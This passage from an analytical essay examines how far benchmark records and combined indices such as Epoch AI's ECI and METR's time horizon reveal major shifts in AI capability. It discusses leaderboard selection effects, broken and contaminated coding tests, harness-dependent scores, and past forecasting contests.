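Then 40 of the models that mark a shift set a record, and so do 475 ordinary ones. Of the 515 record-setters, 40 mark a shift, which is 7.8 per cent. Of the 485 models without a record, 10 mark a shift, which is 2.1 per cent. In symbols, with *S* for a shift and *R* for a record, this is Bayes' theorem:

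P(*S* | *R*) = P(*R* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*R* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*R* | not *S*) P(not *S*)]

= (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.078.

So somebody who started at 5 per cent should move to about 8 per cent after seeing a record, and to about 2 per cent after seeing none. The table shows how these estimates change when records are rarer, starting from the same 5 per cent in all three rows.

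| Invented case | Chance of a record if there is a shift | Chance of a record if there isn't | Chance of a shift after a record | Chance of a shift after no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records are common | 80% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary models rarely set them | 80% | 5% | 45.7% | 1.1% |
| All models rarely set them | 20% | 2% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

In the second row, a record is strong evidence of a major shift, because few ordinary models set one. A record is also strong evidence in the third row, but the lack of one there is little evidence against a shift, because most models that mark a shift don't set a record either. GPT-3 set few records, which is a reason to take the third row seriously.

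How rare records are depends partly on what counts as a record. Suppose an ordinary new model has a one-in-ten chance of leading on any given benchmark, and its developer reports results on 12 of them. If the chances were independent, the model would lead on at least one with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 72 per cent. They aren't independent, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, and this lowers the figure. But the developer also chooses which 12 results to report, which raises it. "Leads on at least one benchmark" therefore belongs, at best, in the first row of the table.

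Some leads are also due to chance. According to an Oxford-led review of language-model benchmarks, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, many "wins" could be luck if no statistical tests are run. Scores can also rise for reasons other than luck that have little to do with ability, and there are good examples from the last two years.

### The best of several tries

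Chatbot Arena rates and ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The site has no answer key that could leak into a model's training data, so it seemed to avoid one of the main problems with ordinary benchmarks.

Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site's leaderboard and published only the best one's result (recounted in Landgrebe and Smith, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). This can raise a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten will be about 15 points above the true rating on average, while the rating of a rival that enters only one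 version will on average equal its true rating.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed voters proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The makers of proprietary models therefore gathered more data about what voters like. The researchers believe this led to "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality."

The best-known case is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. One of its models appeared near the top of Chatbot Arena, but voters were rating an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. Wohnig and colleagues also mention allegations that Llama 4 scored higher on other benchmarks because its training data included paraphrased test questions. They present these only as allegations, whereas anyone could check that the two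 Chatbot Arena versions were different.

Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible, conclude that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user. This conclusion goes further than these findings support, since voters may prefer an answer because it is right. But a company that can try many versions on the same voters will gradually learn to please them, and some of what it learns won't help anyone else.

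### Broken tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a while the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems, each a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a change. It doesn't get the tests that check the change, which come from the people who originally fixed the problem.

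OpenAI assembled the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older version of the benchmark, and OpenAI removed those with obvious defects. By early 2026 the record had risen from 74.9 per cent to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

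The audit covered 138 problems that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common defect was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. One task, for instance, is to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints, but the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for extra features that the description left out.

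That makes about 82 defective problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would therefore score about 84 per cent, only three points above the record.

But some models did have inside knowledge, because the 12 projects are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter in a particular version. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had gained in six months. OpenAI doesn't claim that GPT-5.2 solved them all from memory, and memory may not explain other models' gains. Still, a gain of this size could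 have come from memory, without any improvement in programming ability.

To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 also supplied a comment that a programmer had left in the code. The examples prove that contamination happened, but the audit doesn't estimate how many points it added to each model's score.

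The two defects make each other worse. Overly strict tests alone would lower every model's score. But when some models have been trained on the original fix, strict tests favour the ones that can reproduce it, and the problems that have such tests determine which of the leading models ranks first.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because it sells models that compete on this benchmark. But Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" in a separate review, *SWE-bench Verified*.

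OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong objected under the title *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. A few months later OpenAI audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the code and the tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from the agents, and their review found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody closely examined the tasks the filter did not flag.

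Some of these defects raise scores. On 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers picked most often was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents' review put that share at 4.1 per cent. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect good guesses about what a strict test required, but they can't all be evidence of correct work.

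Landgrebe and Smith treat the gap between about 23 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro at its release and over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified as a sign of contamination, though they grant that the newer test was harder. Models went on to reach 80 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro within months, which suggests that difficulty explains more of the gap than they allow. However, SWE-Bench Pro has so many broken tasks that it is hard to judge how much of that rise was real.

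### Two scores on the same day

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It sets which tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and what information it keeps from one step to the next. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on which of two harnesses the testers used.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves, as Buntz explained in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra and reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

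Its standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward the notes a model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at full effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9 per cent. According to TNW, news reports, including its own launch report, compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness.

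OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapter. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argued that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol finished all six once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. The standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, and low scores may reflect that loss.

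Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is the better measure of what it can do in good conditions. Measuring its improvement over Sol requires the same harness for both models, which gives 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. That is still an eightfold increase, so the misleading comparison exaggerated a real and very large gain.

Smaller differences in set-up can decide which model leads when scores are close. In tests by Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, varied between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently and allow different amounts of randomness in the answers. Beating the previous record by two points on such a test means little unless both models were run with the same settings.

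### When a flawed test still ranks models correctly

Records still have some value, because a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose two models solve 60 and 70 per cent of sound tasks, but 30 per cent of a benchmark's tasks are broken and mark every answer wrong. The models will score 42 and 49 per cent. Both scores are far too low, but the better model is still ahead. The ImageNet rankings that held up on other image datasets are evidence that models can keep their order even when their scores change.

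This defence works only if the flaws affect all models about equally, and often they don't. Stanford University (2025), reporting on a study of faulty benchmark questions, warns that such questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. For example, a model that has memorised the fixes in SWE-bench Verified can pass flawed tasks that models that haven't memorised them can't.

The way a test is built can have the same effect without anyone cheating. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions whose organisers, they say, chose five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong. If two equally good models each answer half of all questions correctly, independently of each other, and a test keeps only the questions the first model failed, the first will score about zero and the second about 50 per cent. A new model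 can therefore look like a big advance over the five original ones because nobody used it to choose the questions.

A large lead and a secret test both help rule out these explanations. A team can't train on questions it has never seen, and choosing the luckiest of ten versions won't add 50 points. ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games, which is one reason the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 deserves attention. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. A record like this belongs nearer the second row of the table above than the first. Whether it also marks a major shift depends on how much later progress comes from whatever produced the gain.

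A large jump may be informative even when it isn't a record. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot. Its previous model, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6, and GPT-6 Astra 29.8. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says that Fable 5.2 beat "most" AI systems built to control robots, so one of those systems probably still holds the record. Fable 5.2 also led the programming test FrontierSWE v2, with 69.9 per cent to Astra's 65.5. The robot result is a single score that Anthropic reported itself, but if outsiders can reproduce it, it will be more interesting than the programming result, because a general model will have more than doubled its predecessor's score in a new field.

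### ImageNet in 2012

AlexNet is the standard example of a record that marked a major shift. Entrants in the ImageNet competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if none of its five guesses was right. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up's was 26.2 per cent, so the established methods had stopped improving, at least for that year.

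Luck can't explain AlexNet's lead of almost 11 percentage points, because with 100,000 test photographs the standard error of the difference between the two programs is about 0.2 points. AlexNet's makers couldn't have trained it on the answers, because the organisers kept them secret. They used some extra training photographs for the winning entry, but a version trained without these had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, so the extra data explains only about a tenth of the lead.

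AlexNet was also a different kind of program. It learned its own features, while the other leading entries relied on features that people had designed by hand. Its makers could attribute the result to the size of network that graphics cards allowed, and other researchers could increase that size further. A ten-point gain from combining the votes of more programs would have been just as much of a record, but would have given other researchers less to build on.

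Others quickly took the method further. By the 2013 competition, most entrants were using neural networks, and the winning error rate fell below 12 per cent. AlexNet counts as a major shift because of this later work. In 2012, people could see that a method most of them had dismissed had won by a huge margin on a hidden test and seemed to have room to grow. That was enough to justify a large change of mind, though statistical speech recognition began with much less evidence.

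Even in the ImageNet competition, six of the eight winners changed the direction of the field far less than AlexNet or ResNet did. ResNet, the 2015 winner, has a good claim to be a second major shift after AlexNet because it introduced shortcut connections between layers that Transformers also use.

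## Do combined indices solve the problem?

Luck, leaked answers or a favourable harness can give a model a record on one test, but they are much less likely to do so on forty. This is why combining many benchmarks into one index is attractive. A plain average won't work, because models are tested on different benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would average higher than a model tested only on hard ones. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, deals with this by estimating each test's difficulty from the same scores it uses to rate the models.

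### From scores to a scale

The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. Epoch AI treats a model as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. This sounds circular, but it only means that the two sets of numbers have to be worked out together. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

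σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its steepness, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The curve flattens near 0 and 100 per cent, so a benchmark provides little information about models that fail or pass almost everything.

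We can convert a score *p* back to a distance by rearranging the formula: *C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1−*p*))/α. Suppose one model scores 88 per cent on a test, another scores 27 per cent, and the steepness α is 1. The first is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 units above the test's difficulty and the second is 0.99 units below it, so they are about three units apart. If the steepness were 2, the same scores would put them about one and a half units apart.

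The same arithmetic can compare models that never took the same test. For example, an old model might score 50 per cent on an easy test and a new model 50 per cent on a hard one, while a third model takes both and scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both tests have a steepness of 1, the third model's scores put their difficulties three units apart, so the new model is three units ahead of the old one. But this estimate depends on the third model's scores. If a bad harness had lowered its score on the hard test from 40 per cent to 27, the correct gap would be 2.4 units.

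A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the scores. A critical essay from 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reports about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the data, which means roughly 300 numbers to estimate. The typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four results before it gives a model a combined score.

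The formula doesn't fix the zero or the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Epoch AI therefore chose two anchors, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points is not 50 per cent better than one with 100.

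Combining tests helps most with errors that differ from test to test. Because developers may report only their best results, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. But if a developer has tuned a model for many popular benchmarks at once, all its scores will be too high, and so will the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than other developers.

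### Do the tests agree?

An index like this makes sense only if models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was only slightly lower for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for pairs from the same category (0.79).

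Part of this agreement is to be expected because the models span several years. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank those two in the same order. Two tests could agree perfectly about models released years apart and still disagree about two rivals released in the same month, which are the models people usually want to compare.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Burnham, examines the same question using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between models, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so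 it looks like general capability. However, many models had missing scores, which Burnham filled in from models with similar results, and this may have made test scores seem more correlated than they are.

Release dates don't explain all of the agreement. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance across five tests and 19 models. After each test's upward trend over time was subtracted, it still accounted for 77 per cent. Models that scored well for their release date on one test usually did so on the others.

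Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model scale. Such a factor would be a poor way to tell whether a scaled-up model had gained anything besides size. The ECI doesn't seem to have this problem with recent leading models, though. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, lower than the much smaller o3-mini at 141.5.

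### Deep and contingent

Burnham's second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which a model acts as an agent, doing office work, operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague who saw it told Burnham, "it's Claude." The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, were all from OpenAI.

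Burnham describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that developers must improve separately, but scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers fund work on every ability. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, belonged to the contingent world. Early language models looked more like the deep one, because learning to predict web text improved their performance on many tasks where specialised programs had been ahead.

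Burnham thinks the Claude component is a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents and coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, although they might do that even if the training generalised well. An uncontaminated test of something unusual could help decide, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen.

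This difference affects whether an index can reveal a major shift. In the deep world, a real advance should raise a model's scores almost everywhere, so the index would rise too. In the contingent world, a model can pull far ahead in one area while its index score barely changes. Suppose an index combines 20 equally steep tests, and a new model matches the leader on 19 of them and is three units better on the last. The best single number for its capability is about 3/20, or 0.15 units, above the leader's.

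GPT-3's place in Epoch AI's index would have depended on what counted as one model. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023, but we can apply its rules to 2020. A copy of BERT fine-tuned for one test has only one result, too few for a score, while GPT-3 had dozens. Without those fine-tuned copies in the index, GPT-3 would have done very well. But if Epoch AI had counted all the fine-tuned copies of a model as one model, the best of these combined models would probably have beaten GPT-3.

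### More than one number

One remedy is to give each model several capabilities. With two, the expected score becomes σ(α<sub>*b*1</sub>*C*<sub>*m*1</sub> + α<sub>*b*2</sub>*C*<sub>*m*2</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>), so a test can depend heavily on one capability and slightly on the other. But many different pairs of capabilities reproduce the same scores equally well, so the analyst has to add assumptions to choose between them. The analyst also needs more data than a single scale would require.

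Krakauer's results show how easily small samples can mislead. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He interprets this as general ability splitting into specialties. But the second figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even four unrelated tests would give a first component that explained at least half the variance on average. When he added models one at a time and kept the old ones, the first component's share stayed above 90 per cent. He calls the results provisional.

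He also removed the common component from the five-test data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, so it is little evidence of trade-offs between abilities. The five tests contributed almost equally to the common component, so the remainders add up to about zero for each model. If the remainders also vary about equally across the five tests, their average correlation must be about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting: competition mathematics with advanced science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

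Kearns keeps several capabilities but uses a model's size to help estimate them, as in a scaling law, and allows for measurement error in the scores. This removed the dominant factor, and the resulting capabilities predicted results on tests left out of the fitting better than a rival method based on scaling laws. Predicting unseen tests is a better check than fitting old ones well, because adding capabilities always improves the fit.

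Epoch AI's simpler solution is to publish separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI chose the categories itself, so these indices can show that a model is unusually good at a known subject but can't reveal a new kind of ability.

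### How much better is ten points better?

On an interval scale, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 40. Epoch AI calls the ECI linear in this sense, meaning a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points.

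*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes even the first claim. The three-unit distance between 27 and 88 per cent comes from the logistic curve, not from the scores themselves. Epoch AI chose that curve because it is the convention, and the essay argues that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well. The table compares the logistic curve with two lopsided alternatives, one that approaches its ceiling quickly and one that approaches it slowly.

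| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 times |
| Quick to reach its ceiling: 1 − exp(−*e*<sup>*x*</sup>) | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 times |
| Slow to reach its ceiling: exp(−*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |

All three curves put the models in the same order and make the second step larger than the first, but they differ in how much larger. The essay grants that this problem is fairly minor by itself, since replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives much the same results (a correlation of about 0.97).

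Its more serious argument is that the way tests are designed could hide a slowdown in progress. Benchmark builders want to distinguish between current models, so they write tests that are hard but not impossible for those models. If real progress slowed while each new test became better at magnifying small differences, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The fitted steepness is supposed to correct for this, but the correction works only if every test's curve has the same basic shape. School examiners meet a similar problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method.

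The essay applies this to the biggest finding from the index. Epoch AI reports that the top score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared from 2024, and the essay calculates that they are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. As these tests make up more of the index, "general capability" comes to mean something closer to reasoning ability, and reasoning models score higher. One long-running test, WeirdML, shows no acceleration.

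This is a plausible alternative, though the essay's evidence is, by its own account, far from conclusive. WeirdML is only one test, and not a very sensitive one. There is also some support for Epoch AI's index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, reports that capability rose in a straight line over time even though the calculation used no information about dates or computation. A badly distorted scale would be unlikely to produce such a straight line by accident. But if benchmark builders make harder tests as models improve, the line could partly reflect how they build tests.

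The objection has little effect on how models rank. It is a bigger problem for claims that a model is far above the trend, which matter to someone looking for a major shift. A jump that stays large under any reasonable curve is still worth taking seriously, but a gap of only a few points is not.

### A scale in minutes

METR's time horizon is a different sort of scale, because its unit means something to people who have never heard of benchmarks. METR records how long skilled people take to do each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve:

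P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person takes and *h* is the model's horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is almost the ECI formula, but the difficulty of a task comes from a stopwatch instead of from other models' results.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowers the quantity inside σ by 0.6. It would complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the usual focus on the 50 per cent figure for this reason. A program that fails half the time is useful if somebody checks its work, but dangerous otherwise.

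Epoch AI fairly describes its own index, the ECI, as broad but abstract, and METR's measure, the time horizon, as narrow but easy to interpret. The two are closely related. When the ECI was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

A scale in minutes has a true zero, but that doesn't settle how big an advance is. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a larger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the update was about 1.3, while going from one minute to 293 took more than eight. The essay favors something like counting doublings, on the grounds that the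 time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so exponential growth in horizons may correspond to steady growth in ability.

Better results can also lower a model's fitted horizon. According to the essay, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its horizon by about a quarter. The easy tasks come mostly from one collection and the harder ones from another, and a single steepness has to fit both. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the best-fitting curve steeper, so it falls below 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

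METR is also running out of long tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus rightly replies that there is plenty of room left if one demands 80 or 95 per cent success, and the 80 per cent horizon is more useful for many purposes. But with the current tasks, METR can't tell whether a model near the 16-hour limit is slightly better than its predecessor or several times better.

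### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it so dangerous that it gave the model first to organisations that would use it to secure important software. This makes it the best recent model for checking whether a general index missed something.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cybersecurity skills. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones," a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI called the model "a step up" in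 a field that was already improving fast.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

Marcus was less impressed, and cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to say that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He argued that the model was very good at coding but not an important step towards broad intelligence. His claim about the trend is hard to check because Epoch AI's table from September 2026 has no score for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model, the trend for leading models stood at about 159.6 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 156.7 to 164.2. At 14 points a year, a model could be almost four months ahead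 of the trend and still be inside that interval. The closest published score is for Claude Fable 5, released on the same day in June as Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored half a point above the trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Most of these benchmarks are not in the general index, so a model could be near trend on one index and well above it on the other.

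Some sceptics had good reasons to think the two models were equal. *How good is Mythos?* compares early results on "The Last Ones," which Mythos Preview finished three times and GPT-5.5 twice, and stresses how uncertain such small counts are. Epoch AI explains that many early comparisons used nearly saturated tests and a weaker version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder tests then revealed a gap. Even the later version's six completions in ten attempts aren't decisive by themselves. If GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts, two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in six.

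The evidence outside benchmarks is mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious software weaknesses on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, got one minor weakness and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large improvement at using weaknesses, while its advantage in finding them is less clear. AISI also couldn't determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

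On this evidence, Mythos Preview made a large advance in one field. It doesn't yet qualify as a major shift, since these results don't show that a new method produced the gain or that the model could do many new kinds of work. Marcus is right about that much, but a near-trend score on the general index was weak support for it, because the index contained few tests that could show the advance. The average number of steps was not very informative either, since an increase from 16 to 22 looks like ordinary progress. For somebody defending a network, the important change is that an attack that always stopped partway now sometimes succeeds.

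## How have forecasts based on benchmarks turned out?

People use benchmark scores both to judge what AI can do now and to predict what it will do next. Since 2016, researchers and professional forecasters have recorded many such predictions in surveys and contests, and we can now check enough of them to see where they tend to go wrong.

Suppose the best model solves 50 per cent of the problems on a programming test, and a forecaster expects models to reach 70 per cent within a year and make professional programmers much faster. If the score reaches 90 per cent, the forecaster has misjudged the speed of improvement. If it reaches 70 per cent but programmers work no faster, the forecaster has misjudged how the test score relates to practical work. The forecaster has misjudged the direction of progress if both predictions come true but the most important change that year is in something the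 test doesn't cover. This last error is easy to overlook because the predictions themselves were accurate.

### A record on the eve of the deadline

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted what the record on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the results of the first round.

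| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying small pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. On MATH, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, they had considered any score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely so soon. They expected the record to reach 52 per cent by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic because the best model at the time scored about 7 per cent. Models reached 50 per cent three years early. But progress on the altered pictures was slower than the forecasters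 expected.

The MATH record came from a single model, Minerva, whose results Google published on 29 June 2022, the day before the deadline. The previous published record was still about 7 per cent, although Google also mentioned an unpublished result of around 20 per cent. If Google had waited two more days, the forecast of 12.7 per cent might have looked too optimistic, so the size of the miss depended a lot on timing. The forecasters' real mistake was to leave almost no room for a jump on a test that few people had yet tried hard to solve.

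The forecasters may not have put in much effort, because 60 to 70 people shared a prize of $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, and the group was still surprised. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

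Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The record on MATH reached 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, and the record on MMLU reached 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, another prediction site, did slightly better than he did. Those on Hypermind did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, even though Steinhardt calculated that just combining two existing methods would probably achieve 74.2 per cent.

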